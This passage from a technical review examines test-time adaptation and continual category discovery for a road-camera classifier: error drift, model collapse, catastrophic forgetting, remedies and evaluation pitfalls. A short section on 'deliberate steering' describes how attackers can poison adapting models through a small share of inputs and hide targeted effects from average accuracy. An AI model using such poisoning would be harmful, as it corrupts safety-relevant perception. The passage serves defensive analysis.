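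Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, describe how the errors accumulate. They study methods that use two copies of a model. The "student" learns from pseudo-labels, and the "teacher" produces them. After each step, the teacher's weights θ<sup>T</sup> move slightly towards the student's weights θ<sup>S</sup>:

θ<sup>T</sup> ← β θ<sup>T</sup> + (1 − β) θ<sup>S</sup>

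Each student update equals the step that true labels would have produced plus an error from wrong pseudo-labels. Part of this error passes to the teacher. The teacher then produces worse pseudo-labels, which cause larger errors in the student.

Developers use the averaged teacher because it changes slowly, and they commonly set β to 0.999. But this only delays drift. The released weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000.

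### What happens to accuracy

The best test of an update is to run the same model with and without it. Gu and colleagues did this for DP-BOA, and Wu and colleagues did it for TALON. The TALON results all come from the version with the CLIP encoder and include the margin training that spreads categories apart before release.

| Method and data | What changes in use | Overall | Known | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
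| DP-BOA, birds | Nothing | 35.9% | 53.6% | 27.0% |
| | Category statistics | 53.4% | 57.2% | 51.6% |
| DP-BOA, animals | Nothing | 40.2% | 63.7% | 30.5% |
| | Category statistics | 50.7% | 67.6% | 43.7% |
| DP-BOA, pets | Nothing | 54.7% | 55.8% | 54.2% |
| | Category statistics | 59.0% | 63.6% | 56.6% |
| TALON, birds | No updates | 45.7% | 58.6% | 39.2% |
| | Prototypes | 46.7% | 57.7% | 41.2% |
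| | Encoder | 46.7% | 57.8% | 41.1% |
| | Both | 45.5% | 60.7% | 37.8% |
| TALON, car models | No updates | 49.0% | 65.4% | 41.4% |
| | Prototypes | 52.7% | 69.7% | 44.5% |
| | Encoder | 52.1% | 71.1% | 42.9% |
| | Both | 53.5% | 74.2% | 43.6% |
| TALON, pets | No updates | 61.7% | 70.4% | 57.1% |
| | Both | 64.0% | 65.4% | 63.3% |

For DP-BOA, updating improved accuracy on both known and new categories in all three collections. On birds, it nearly doubled accuracy on new species and added 3.6 points on known ones. Both gains exceed the standard deviation between runs, which was 2.6 points for new species and 1.2 for known ones. The 2.4-point gain on new pet categories is within the variation between runs.

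But the frozen version of DP-BOA is a weak baseline, because it presumably describes each new category by its first picture and never updates that description. The comparison shows that a new category needs more than one example, but not whether the model should also keep changing the categories it learned from labels.

The evidence for TALON is mixed. On birds, updating only the prototypes or only the encoder raised accuracy by one point, but updating both left it slightly below that of the frozen model. Adding encoder updates to prototype updates lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 45.5% on birds and raised it from 52.7% to 53.5% on cars. In both cases, accuracy rose on known categories and fell on new ones. Wu and colleagues fixed the random seed and don't report variation between runs for these figures, so differences of about a point may be noise.

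On pets, the two updates together raised overall accuracy by 2.3 points but lowered accuracy on known breeds by 5 points, a loss that again doesn't show in the overall score.

Wu and colleagues also tried TENT, an adaptation method from 2021 that lowers entropy without TALON's safeguards. It reduced overall accuracy on pets from 61.7% to 58.4% and on cars from 49.0% to 48.1%. They explain that methods like TENT address changes in how pictures look when the list of categories is fixed. If the list is incomplete, making the model more confident can lead it to assign new objects to existing categories.

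*PACO* tests a much smaller change, which is to let the acceptance threshold adjust during use. This raised accuracy on birds from 47.1% to 49.7%, with gains on both known and new species. The full method, which keeps the encoder and the known prototypes fixed, is also more accurate on known categories than TALON with the DINO encoder on all seven collections that both papers use. That is encouraging for a design that leaves known categories alone, but the methods also differ in their training and decision rules.

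All these scores use each answer as the model gave it at the time, and average the early part of the stream, when the model had barely changed, with the late part. A model could get worse at recognising bicycles towards the end and still score well overall.

### The order of the inputs

Experiments usually present the categories in random order, but a road camera records the same vehicle for many frames and then perhaps none like it for a week. Long runs of one category moved the prototype in the example.

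Gu and colleagues tested DP-BOA on streams in which pictures of the same category arrived in groups of up to ten. Overall accuracy fell from 53.4% to 50.5% on birds and rose from 32.4% to 35.0% on cars. It barely changed on pets, but accuracy on known pet categories fell from 63.6% to 57.7%. DP-BOA still did better overall than the two older methods in the test, so its advantage does not depend on a random order. However, a camera following another vehicle would see far more than ten pictures of the same category in a row.

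Sójka and colleagues tested models with a fixed list of categories on inputs sorted more strongly by category. Accuracy fell as the runs became longer, even for the more stable methods.

### Long runs

Most experiments on discovery are too short to show slow drift. TALON, for example, gets only about 70 updates from the bird stream. Longer measurements exist for simpler models that adapt to changing image quality without adding categories. These models learn from their own predictions in the same way.

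Sójka and colleagues used photographs with artificial damage such as noise, blur and fog. They ran the standard test sequence 20 times in a row without resetting the model. They also used CCC, a long sequence in which one kind of damage gradually replaces another. The table gives average accuracy over each full test, with the model updated after every batch of 64 photographs.

| Stream | No adaptation | Normalisation only | TENT | Regular resets |
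|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, 20 passes | 56.5% | 79.1% | 20.1% | 81.1% |
| ImageNet-C, 20 passes | 18.0% | 31.4% | 11.1% | 41.7% |
| CCC | 16.8% | 27.3% | 1.2% | 37.0% |
| Average of five streams | 36.4% | 46.4% | 17.4% | 53.3% |

"Normalisation only" means the model rescales its internal values using the average and spread of the current batch. It keeps nothing for the next batch, so errors cannot accumulate. TENT does the same rescaling but also learns from its own confidence, and it ended up well below the model that did not adapt. The last column shows RDumb, which adapts but returns to the released weights at regular intervals.

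Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, got a much better result for TENT, which raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points across 75 combinations of damage type and severity in CIFAR-10-C. They restarted from the released model for each combination, so each run lasted only 50 batches. In a separate test, they ran TENT for 256 batches without a reset and saw no collapse.

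The two studies may disagree because they ran TENT for different lengths of time. Both report 56.5% accuracy without adaptation at the highest severity of damage. TENT raised this to 81.4% in the runs of 50 batches, but averaged 20.1% over the 20 passes, or roughly 47,000 batches. The studies also used different batch sizes, so length may not explain the whole difference. Still, a successful test of a few hundred updates is poor evidence that a model will stay accurate over thousands.

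In Guha Majumdar and Saha's results, the learning step contributed little. Normalisation alone gained 12.2 points, so training the model to be more confident added only about one. TENT did worse than the unadapted model in a few conditions, mostly mild ones such as slight fog or a change in brightness, where the released model was already right at least 90% of the time. A certified camera should be that accurate in most of its approved conditions, so this kind of update can help it only a little and could harm it more.

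Averaging the weights did not prevent the long-run decline either. Sójka and colleagues tested four teacher-student methods on five streams with two batch sizes, 40 cases in all. In 21 of them, accuracy fell at least one point below that of the unadapted model.

Their remedy is to fix the teacher at the released weights and update only the student. The teacher still makes mistakes, but the student's errors can no longer make it worse. With a fixed teacher, the number of cases fell from 21 to three. In a simplified version of one method, accuracy over 20 passes of ImageNet-C rose from 7.9% to 31.3%.

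A fixed teacher also limits how much the student can learn. For CoTTA, one of the four methods, accuracy on the same 20 passes was 52.8% with an averaged teacher and 35.4% with a fixed one. However, the averaged teacher led to a steady rise in the share of pictures that the released model classified correctly and the adapted model got wrong, while this share stayed constant with the fixed teacher. In a run of 100 passes, a version with a very slowly changing average did better than the fixed teacher over the first 20 but later fell well below it.

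That share, called the negative flip rate, matters more for a certificate than average accuracy does. An update that corrects ten wrong answers and makes five correct ones wrong raises average accuracy, but the updated model may now miss pedestrians that the approved model recognised.

### Collapse into a few categories

If errors keep accumulating, a model can end up giving the same few answers to almost every input. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, call this model collapse. If the model predicts a category slightly too often, that category receives extra pseudo-labels, the next update makes the model more confident in it, and the category then receives even more.

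They tracked ten categories while ETA, another method that lowers entropy, adapted to the hardest version of CCC. All categories were equally common in the stream. The model predicted a wide range of them at first, but the variety dropped abruptly, and eventually it assigned no pictures to any of the ten. ETA's accuracy on these streams was 0.3%, compared with 1.3% for the unadapted model, so neither was useful on a task this hard.

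Models can decline more slowly on easier streams. On one set of pictures with 109 categories, ETA's score fell from 41.2% on its first pass through a cycle of four visual styles to 34.2% on its twentieth. The unadapted model scored 32.5%, so ETA had lost most of its early gain. On another repeated stream, however, ETA improved from 30.6% to 35.8%.

Collapse is common but not inevitable. *IMSE* (2026) describes a method that remained stable when the same 15 kinds of damage returned ten times with different pictures. Collapse also affects text models. In *CTTA-T* (2025), existing adaptation methods collapsed on long sequences of tasks because of errors in their pseudo-labels, while the proposed method stayed stable or declined only slightly.

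Lim and colleagues detect the danger without labels by measuring how strongly each batch's predictions concentrate on a few categories. If the concentration rises above its recent average, they reset part of the model to its released weights, starting with the layers nearest the output. Averaged over the three difficulty levels of CCC, ETA scored 20.9% without resets, 32.9% with full resets at fixed intervals and 36.7% with selective resets.

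The concentration measure cannot distinguish a collapsing model from a working one on an unusual stretch of road, such as a motorway where nearly every object is a car or a lorry. Lim and colleagues argue that a reset is still useful in such cases, since learning from a batch dominated by a few categories would bias the model towards them.

Resets would be harder to use in a discovery model, because it has a growing list of categories as well as weights. Restoring the whole released model would delete every category found since release. If only the encoder were restored and those categories were kept, the model would compare vectors from the old encoder with prototypes from a newer one. Wu and colleagues say that rapidly changing streams and very large numbers of new categories could make TALON unstable, but their experiments do not include streams long enough to show how serious this would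 be.

### Deliberate steering

In all the cases so far, the harmful inputs arrived by chance, but someone could also choose them on purpose. If a model learns from whatever it receives, anyone who controls some of its inputs can influence its training without access to its software or original data. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes this as implicit trust in incoming data.

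An attacker can need only a small share of the inputs. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which a few malicious inputs substantially reduced the accuracy of adapting models. An attacker may also target only certain inputs and leave the rest of the model's behaviour looking normal, so average accuracy would reveal little. Most of this research concerns models with a fixed list of categories. A discovery model has the same weakness, and its inputs can also add categories to its list.

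## Catastrophic forgetting when the new data have no labels

A camera that learns about cargo cycles can get worse at recognising pedestrians, even if no pedestrians appear in the new data. Researchers call a sharp loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

### How one lesson damages another

Forgetting occurs because a neural network uses the same weights for all its categories. Training adjusts these weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model's answers are wrong. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient.

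Suppose the model takes a step of size *s* to learn a new task. The loss on the old task then changes by about

−*s* × (*g*<sub>old</sub> · *g*<sub>new</sub>)

where *g*<sub>old</sub> and *g*<sub>new</sub> are the gradients of the two losses. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the dot product is positive and the step helps with both tasks. If they point in opposing directions, it is negative and the old loss rises. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) calls these cases synergy and interference. An earlier paper, *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018), proposed training networks so that the gradients of different examples agree more often.

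A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, can show interference. It adds *a* to an object's "bicycle" score if the object has pedals and *b* if it has an open frame. A bicycle has both and should score 1. A cargo cycle with a closed box has only the pedals. The model has already put the cargo cycle in a new category, so the pseudo-label sets its target "bicycle" score to 0. The loss is half the squared error.

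| With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3 | Bicycle (old) | Cargo cycle (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Target | 1 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.02 | 0.125 |
| Gradient for (*a*, *b*) | (−0.2, −0.2) | (0.5, 0) |

The dot product is −0.1, so a step of size 0.1 on the cargo cycle should raise the bicycle loss by 0.01. The step lowers *a* to 0.45, the bicycle's score falls to 0.75, and its loss rises by 0.01125. Both objects' scores depend on the pedal weight, but reducing their losses requires moving it in opposite directions.

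The formula missed the last 0.00125 because it treats the loss as a straight slope. That small remainder matters a great deal for a released model, which usually starts close to the best weights for its known categories. There the old gradient is almost zero, and the formula predicts no forgetting. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) proves that at such a minimum all the forgetting comes from second-order and higher terms. The second-order term is

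½ Δ<sup>T</sup>*H*Δ

where Δ is the list of weight changes and *H*, the Hessian, is a table that describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction.

If the example starts at *a* = *b* = 0.5, bicycles score exactly 1 and their gradient is zero. One step on the cargo cycle then adds 0.00125 to the bicycle loss, but ten steps add 0.053 (42 times as much), so testing after one update would reveal almost no forgetting.

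The direction of the change matters as well as its size. Lowering *a* and raising *b* by the same amount leaves the bicycle's score unchanged, so the old loss is flat in that direction. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tries to make the loss flatter before later training, but notes that developers may not know which direction that training will take. The developer of a discovery model also doesn't know which categories will turn up.

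The problem is older than modern image models. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, and then on 17 involving the number two. After one round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set correctly. In 1990, Ratcliff reported similar losses in models of recognition memory and found that adding hidden units did not help. These networks could learn both sets when trained on them together. The two-weight example also has a solution for both objects, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, but training on cargo cycles alone lowers *a* to 0 and leaves *b* at 0.5, so bicycles score 0.5.

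### Forgetting without changing a weight

Adding a prototype can also shrink a known category while the weights stay fixed, as the example of bicycles with large front boxes showed. In the two-dimensional drawing, bicycles lie between −30 and +30 degrees, with their prototype at 0. When a cargo cycle at 50 degrees opens a new category, the boundary falls halfway, at 25 degrees. If bicycles are evenly spread over their range, one in twelve is now classified as a cargo cycle.

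The effect can be stronger if the model also stores how widely each category spreads, as DP-BOA does. Dai and Chauhan (2025), in *Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, describe a Bayesian method of this kind. It measures distance in units of each category's spread, so a category can take in more distant inputs as it widens. In the bicycle example, with a spread of 15 degrees for bicycles, the boundary moves as the new category widens:

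| Spread of the cargo-cycle category | Boundary | Bicycles lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 30° | None |
| 15° | 25° | 8% |
| 25° | 18.75° | 19% |

A full probability density also penalises width, which would move the last boundary back to about 22 degrees.

Dai and Chauhan's method gradually fits the spread of each new category, which starts narrow and widens. They observed that accuracy on new categories rises at first, with no loss on earlier ones. As the new categories widen further, they begin to overlap the earlier ones, and eventually the accuracy lost on earlier categories exceeds the accuracy gained on new ones. The method therefore stops fitting when the new categories are about as wide as the average earlier one.

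Without this early stop, accuracy on known bird species fell by 29.2 points over five sessions instead of 6.7, while accuracy on new species improved by only 4.3 points. The encoder was frozen throughout, so none of that loss came from changes to its weights. The result also clearly illustrates the trade-off between stability (keeping earlier abilities) and plasticity (being able to learn new ones).

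A model loses some accuracy on its original categories even when the new data have perfect labels, because adding categories gives it more ways to be wrong. For each of four datasets, Dai and Chauhan trained one model on half the categories and another on all of them, using correct labels for both. The second model was 3.5 to 6.9 points less accurate on the categories both had learned. They call this "inevitable forgetting". A manufacturer that adds categories to a certified classifier should therefore expect to retest the original ones, however carefully it trains the new version.

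### Replaying old examples

The most direct remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data. In the two-weight model, training on bicycles and cargo cycles together leads to the solution that suits both. *Grow and Merge* keeps a small set of typical pictures for each category, with true labels for the known categories. For new categories, it first discards the half of the pictures that lie furthest from their neighbours, then stores typical examples of the rest with their pseudo-labels.

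Replay takes storage, and keeping footage of people on public roads raises privacy problems. Storing pseudo-labels is also risky, because the model trains again on any wrong ones in every later session.

### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old pictures during new training. After the old task, it estimates how important each weight *i* is and stores that as *F<sub>i</sub>*. It then adds a penalty to the new loss:

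(λ/2) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *F<sub>i</sub>* (θ<sub>*i*</sub> − θ<sub>*i*</sub>*)²

Here θ<sub>*i*</sub>* is the old value of the weight, θ<sub>*i*</sub> is its current value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty applies to each weight separately, without accounting for how a rise in *b* could make up for a fall in *a*, so it can rule out good solutions. In the example, both weights are equally important when they start at *a* = *b* = 0.5. With λ = 1, training on cargo cycles settles at *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.5. Bicycles then score 0.75 and cargo cycles 0.25, so both are partly wrong, although another pair of weights would get both right.

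The full Hessian contains that information, but it has an entry for every pair of weights. For an encoder with 86 million weights, a common size in these experiments, it has more than seven quadrillion entries. *CGaLore* (2026), which adapts speech-recognition models, calls forming the full Hessian infeasible. Its method uses old-task curvature to choose safer directions for training, which requires some of the old data.

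Stored importance values can also go out of date. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) tests how well summaries saved after one task track later forgetting of that task. In sequences where forgetting was slow, the total elastic-weight penalty scored only 0.26, −0.02 and 0.22 on three datasets, while a stored second-order estimate scored up to 0.79. But where forgetting was fast, older estimates tracked it less well. On one dataset, the score fell from 0.72 for the most recent summary to 0.01 for the oldest.

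Another approach removes the harmful part of each step. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* stores gradient directions from earlier tasks and makes each new step perpendicular to them. This eliminates first-order forgetting for the tasks those directions represent, but does not protect old categories without a stored direction. In the example, a step that keeps *a* + *b* constant leaves the bicycle's score at 1, but lowers the cargo-cycle loss only about half as much as an unrestricted step.

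### Freezing or separating parts

Freezing an encoder prevents forgetting but also stops it from learning features it missed. In *Freeze and Cluster*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether preventing forgetting is worth that limitation. They split the 200 bird species into four sessions of 50, with labels in the first session only. An existing continual-learning method reached 80.9% final accuracy when every session had labels, while their best adaptation of it to unlabelled data reached 55.5%.

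The researchers also found that the quality of the feature vectors improved steadily from session to session when they trained the whole encoder with labels, but became significantly worse when they trained it without them. They attribute the decline to accumulated errors in the pseudo-labels. Their own method trains the encoder in the labelled session, then freezes it, clusters each later batch and trains only the final classifier. It reached 66.2% on the birds. On 196 car models it reached 35.6%, compared with 77.7% for training with labels and 31.3% for the method that kept adapting without labels.

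Freezing the encoder did not stop the classifier from forgetting earlier categories. In one test, Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained the classifier only on each session's pseudo-labels, and its accuracy on the first 50 species fell to zero. When they also trained it on artificial feature vectors for earlier categories, its accuracy on the first 50 was 77.3%. Their later sessions contained only new species, so the artificial vectors were the only training data for earlier ones in those sessions.

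Developers can also use separate parts of the model for different categories, for example by giving each new task its own weights. The model then grows, and it has to choose the right part for each input. *GOAL* reserves a fixed direction for every category before training starts. With *K* categories, the cosine between any two directions is −1/(*K* − 1), so with 100 categories they are all about 90.6 degrees apart. The encoder learns to place known categories along their assigned directions, and new categories receive unused ones. The targets stay fixed, but the encoder still changes, and the developer has to set the maximum number of categories in advance.

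### Storing categories as distributions

The artificial vectors that helped the classifier were generated from stored statistics about each category. *Happy* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version, storing the average vector of each earlier category and one spread shared by all of them. During later training, the method draws random vectors from these distributions and trains the classifier to label them correctly. It draws more often from categories that resemble others, because those are easier to confuse.

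Happy does not need to keep photographs, which avoids much of the burden of replay. But stored distributions, like stored prototypes, go out of date when the encoder changes. Happy therefore also penalises the encoder for moving away from its state in the previous session. When Ma and colleagues removed that penalty, average accuracy on new bird species fell from 53.1% to 37.2%.

More detailed descriptions need more data. In Dai and Chauhan's experiments, each new bird species had about 25 pictures, too few to reliably estimate the spread directly when each feature vector had 384 numbers even after compression. Using a direct estimate, which also ruled out the early stop, cut final accuracy on the birds from 66.4% to 27.1%.

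### What missing labels make harder

All these remedies rely on the model being able to identify what it should protect. In the standard experiments, each unlabelled session mixes many pictures of new categories with fewer pictures of earlier ones. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the first session contains 4,000 pictures from ten new categories and 1,250 from the 50 known ones. If the pictures were labelled, those 1,250 could be used for replay without storing any old pictures, but because they are not, the model has to infer which ones belong to known categories.

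Without labels, a model often mistakes new categories for ones it already knows. Ma and colleagues found that, without a correction for bias, the model put 63% of test pictures from the new CIFAR-100 categories into known ones after the first session. If a model has put cargo cycles into its bicycle category in this way, a method that prevents forgetting by preserving that category will also keep the cargo cycles in it.

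Better accuracy on earlier categories can hide a failure to recognise new ones. In one of their tests, adding only the remedies against forgetting to a basic model raised average accuracy on earlier categories from 58.7% to 66.3%, but accuracy on new categories stayed at 2.0%. When the parts that help discovery were also included, accuracy rose to 71.8% on earlier categories and 51.4% on new ones, so recognising new objects as new also protected the earlier categories.

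The correction in *Happy* encourages the model to divide its average prediction evenly between earlier and new categories. This reduced the share of new pictures that the model put in known categories from 63% to 10%. On a road where new kinds of vehicle are rare, the same correction could cause the model to assign ordinary bicycles to new categories, though the paper does not test this case.

Dai and Chauhan first cluster the unlabelled pictures, then compare them with the stored distributions and correct the assignments. This method separated new from earlier categories with about 95% accuracy on three larger datasets, but only about 65% on the bird dataset.

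*Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (Xiong, Lai and Wang, 2026) avoids some of these decisions. Its method looks for pictures whose two most likely categories have nearly equal probabilities, or on which two copies of the model disagree. If the top probabilities are 45% and 42%, for example, the gap is 7% of the smaller probability, which is below the 15% cut-off. The method gives such a picture a temporary "virtual" category, and training then moves it away from clearly wrong categories without pulling it towards either candidate. Because the method depends on detecting the model's uncertainty, it still treats a confident mistake as a normal pseudo-label.

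### How researchers measure forgetting

Most of these studies label half the categories and introduce the rest over five unlabelled sessions. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, training starts with 50 labelled categories and each session adds 10. For the bird dataset and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, training starts with 100 and each session adds 20.

*Grow and Merge* introduced the two usual measures:

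*M<sub>f</sub>* = max<sub>*t*</sub> (ACC<sup>0</sup><sub>known</sub> − ACC<sup>*t*</sup><sub>known</sub>)

*M<sub>d</sub>* = ACC<sup>*T*</sup><sub>new</sub>

The forgetting measure *M<sub>f</sub>* is the largest drop in accuracy on known categories after any session *t*. The discovery measure *M<sub>d</sub>* is the accuracy on new categories after the last session, *T*. Later papers changed both measures. They usually average *M<sub>d</sub>* over all sessions, and Dai and Chauhan define *M<sub>f</sub>* as the drop after the last session, even if an earlier drop was larger.

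The meaning of "old" also varies. In some tables it covers only the categories the model learned with labels. In others it covers all categories from before the current session, including those the model discovered itself. By the fifth session on CIFAR-100, the broader definition covers 90 categories instead of 50. The larger set is harder, so the same model appears to forget much more.

Both versions are averages, so they can hide a serious loss in one category. Ma and colleagues also report accuracy for the worst of the 50 known CIFAR-100 categories. After five sessions, it was 65.1% without extra practice on difficult categories and 70.2% with it.

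### Results over five sessions

Overall accuracy covers the same categories in every paper, so it is the safest figure to compare. This table shows overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 and also splits the results for *GOAL* into known and discovered categories.

| Method | Before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy (Ma and colleagues) | 90.4% | 80.4% | 74.1% | 68.2% | 62.3% | 60.0% |
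| *GOAL* | 91.0% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 71.8% | 66.6% | 61.5% |
| Virtual categories (Xiong and colleagues) | 90.6% | 83.2% | 76.3% | 70.6% | 65.0% | 61.3% |
| Bayesian method (Dai and Chauhan) | 91.7% | 88.4% | 86.0% | 83.6% | 82.7% | 81.2% |
| *GOAL*, known only | 91.0% | 86.4% | 84.0% | 82.8% | 83.8% | 79.2% |
| *GOAL*, discovered only | – | 65.1% | 62.4% | 53.5% | 45.1% | 43.8% |

Forgetting explains only part of a fall in overall accuracy. Overall accuracy for *GOAL* fell by 29.5 points, but accuracy on the known categories fell by only 11.8. Much of the remaining fall came from the growing number of discovered categories in the test, which the model never recognised as well as the known ones.

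The paper reports that *GOAL* reduced forgetting by 16.1 percentage points and improved discovery by 3.2 points compared with Happy, averaged over four datasets. Average forgetting fell from 26.4 to 10.3 points, a relative reduction of 61%.

However, this comparison uses different meanings of "old". On CIFAR-100, Happy's forgetting score of 29.4 points is its starting accuracy minus its accuracy on all 90 earlier categories, while the score of 11.8 for *GOAL* covers only the 50 known ones. The table confirms this, since *GOAL*'s final overall accuracy of 61.5% is the plain average of 79.2% and 43.8%, as it would be if each figure covered 50 categories.

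Ma and colleagues report that Happy's forgetting on the labelled categories alone was 11.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 9.8 on Tiny-ImageNet. *GOAL* forgot slightly more, at 11.8 and 11.7 points. Its overall accuracy was still 1.5 and 2.6 points higher, apparently because it recognised discovered categories better. The reported 3.2-point discovery gain is also hard to interpret, because Happy's figure covers the categories that are new in each session, while *GOAL*'s covers everything discovered so far.

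The next table shows forgetting in percentage points, only for categories that had labels. The figures for ImageNet-100 and birds from Xiong and colleagues are calculated from their session results.

| Method | Figures from | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet-100 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | Ma and colleagues | 11.2 | 9.8 | – | – |
| Happy | Dai and Chauhan | 12.1 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 3.2 |
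| Happy | Xiong and colleagues | – | 8.7 | 3.8 | 13.2 |
| *GOAL* | *GOAL* | 11.8 | 11.7 | 3.2 | 14.4 |
| Virtual categories | Xiong and colleagues | – | 9.2 | 4.3 | 11.8 |
| Bayesian method | Dai and Chauhan | 6.9 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6.7 |

A low forgetting score can simply mean that the model learned little. Two research groups ran Happy on the bird dataset. Ma and colleagues' own experiment showed 13.2 points of forgetting and an average accuracy of 53.1% on new species, while the other group's showed 3.2 points and 35.3%. The gap in forgetting is larger than most of the differences between methods.

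Xiong and colleagues report relative discovery gains of 10.2% to 15.2% over Happy, or about 5.3 percentage points on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Forgetting on Tiny-ImageNet was half a point worse. In their CIFAR-100 results, "old" refers to the 50 known categories in session four but to all 90 earlier categories in session five, as the arithmetic shows. The drop in "old" accuracy between those sessions, from 81.9% to 62.7%, therefore compares different sets of categories. Overall accuracy fell only from 65.0% to 61.3%.

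The virtual-category method's advantage over Happy also depends on who ran Happy. On ImageNet-100, the virtual-category method finished at 76.7%, compared with 75.0% for Happy in the same study, but Ma and colleagues had published 78.6% for Happy.

The Bayesian method has the strongest results. Dai and Chauhan report a final overall accuracy 15.2 points above the best earlier method, averaged over the four datasets. On CIFAR-100, their method came within 4.5 points of a model trained on all 100 categories with labels. It freezes its encoder after the labelled stage, so the result supports Zhang, Yu and colleagues' case for freezing. However, the method also differs from its rivals in how it trains the encoder and describes categories.

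It forgot more in a harder test with labels for only 10% of the categories and nine unlabelled sessions. The loss on known categories rose from 6.9 to 18.3 points on CIFAR-100 and from 6.7 to 28.5 on the birds. Part of that loss was inevitable, since the CIFAR-100 model began with ten categories to choose from and ended with 100. The number of sessions may matter less than the growth in the number of categories. When *GOAL* spread the same 50 new CIFAR-100 categories over ten sessions instead of five, forgetting stayed at about 11.9 points.

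## What a discovered category means, and who names it

Suppose the road camera has kept all its approved categories and put 300 similar pictures into a new one. The software stores this category as a number, say 14, with a prototype and a count. An engineer cannot tell from this record what the pictures have in common or how the car should react to the next one.

Group 14 could be cargo cycles. The car should then brake for them as it does for bicycles, and the manufacturer should test whether it does. The group could also be ordinary bicycles in low winter sun, which belong back in the bicycle category. Or it could be the same pale blur in every frame, caused by a smear on the lens that needs cleaning. Braking for the blur would be dangerous, because nothing is there and the driver behind may not expect it.

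Discovery methods cannot tell these cases apart. They group feature vectors by similarity, and a lighting effect can make vectors similar just as a shared body shape can. *Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) gives the first two cases different names. A semantic shift brings new kinds of object, such as electric scooters, and a domain shift shows familiar objects under different conditions. *CONCLAD* (Rios, Ndiour and colleagues, 2024) lists detecting both shifts together, with little or no labelling, among the remaining challenges.

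### Why a car cannot measure its own accuracy

The accuracy figures for discovery in the earlier sections all come from tests in which researchers knew the true class of every picture. Researchers need those labels to match groups to classes when they calculate clustering accuracy, and a car in traffic doesn't have them. In *SECOS*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to the standard evaluation for this reason and argue that methods that depend on it cluster pictures rather than classify them.

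The car could still compute how tightly group 14 is packed or how confident its assignments are, but a group caused by a smear on the lens might score very well on both. The manufacturer could label a sample of the footage afterwards to measure accuracy, but someone would first have to decide what the true classes are, which is still unsettled for group 14.

### Semantic mismapping

The matching can also hide errors in laboratory tests. Many recent models have a fixed output for each known category, and training on labels ties that output to the category. The standard matching still treats every output as an anonymous group. Wang and colleagues use the term "semantic mismapping" for cases where the matching assigns a known category's output to a different class.

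Their worked example, recast for the road, has 51 bicycles (a known category) and 51 cargo cycles (a new one).

| Model's answer | Bicycles | Cargo cycles |
|---|---|---|
| "Bicycle" | 7 | 46 |
| Group 14 | 44 | 5 |

If the output "bicycle" is taken to mean bicycle, 12 of the 102 answers are correct. Swapping the meanings of the two outputs makes 90 correct, so the standard matching procedure swaps them and gives an accuracy of 88% instead of 12%. The braking software would still receive "bicycle" for 46 cargo cycles.

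Wang and colleagues also prove when this happens. For each output in a proposed swap, subtract the answers that the new matching would count as correct from those that the old one counts, then add up the results:

(7 − 46) + (5 − 44) = −78

The swap raises the score whenever the total is negative. The same test works for longer cycles, in which A's output goes to B, B's to C and C's back to A.

Their alternative score keeps the meanings of the known outputs fixed and matches only the new groups to the new classes. A cargo cycle labelled "bicycle" then always counts as an error, as does a bicycle placed in group 14. They applied both scores to the same predictions from seven combinations of method and encoder. The table gives the results for one combination, the SimGCD classifier with the CLIP encoder.

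| Pictures | New, standard score | New, fixed meanings | Known, standard score | Known, fixed meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Birds | 65.1% | 64.4% | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Car models | 64.1% | 59.4% | 83.7% | 89.0% |
| Herbarium 19 | 38.3% | 12.6% | 64.4% | 77.3% |

Herbarium 19 is a collection of pressed plants in 683 classes, many of them hard to tell apart. On this collection, the standard score overstated accuracy on new classes by 25.6 points, the largest gap in the study, and understated accuracy on known classes by 13 points. The matching had assigned 119 of the 341 known outputs to new classes and another four to the wrong known class. Changing the score also moved this model from second place to seventh and another from sixth to first.

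On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, the two scores agreed for all seven combinations. On birds, they differed by at most two points for new species. This suggests that the bird results in earlier sections are not badly inflated, although those results came from other methods.

Wang and colleagues then changed the training to reduce the errors. One added term pushes the share of pictures assigned to known categories towards an estimate of their real share, and another pushes the new prototypes apart. With meanings fixed, accuracy on new plants rose from 12.6% to 43.6%, but accuracy on known ones fell from 77.3% to 57.9%. The standard score showed a loss of only 7.5 points on known plants, so an engineer who relied on it would have missed more than half of the loss in the categories that a certificate covers.

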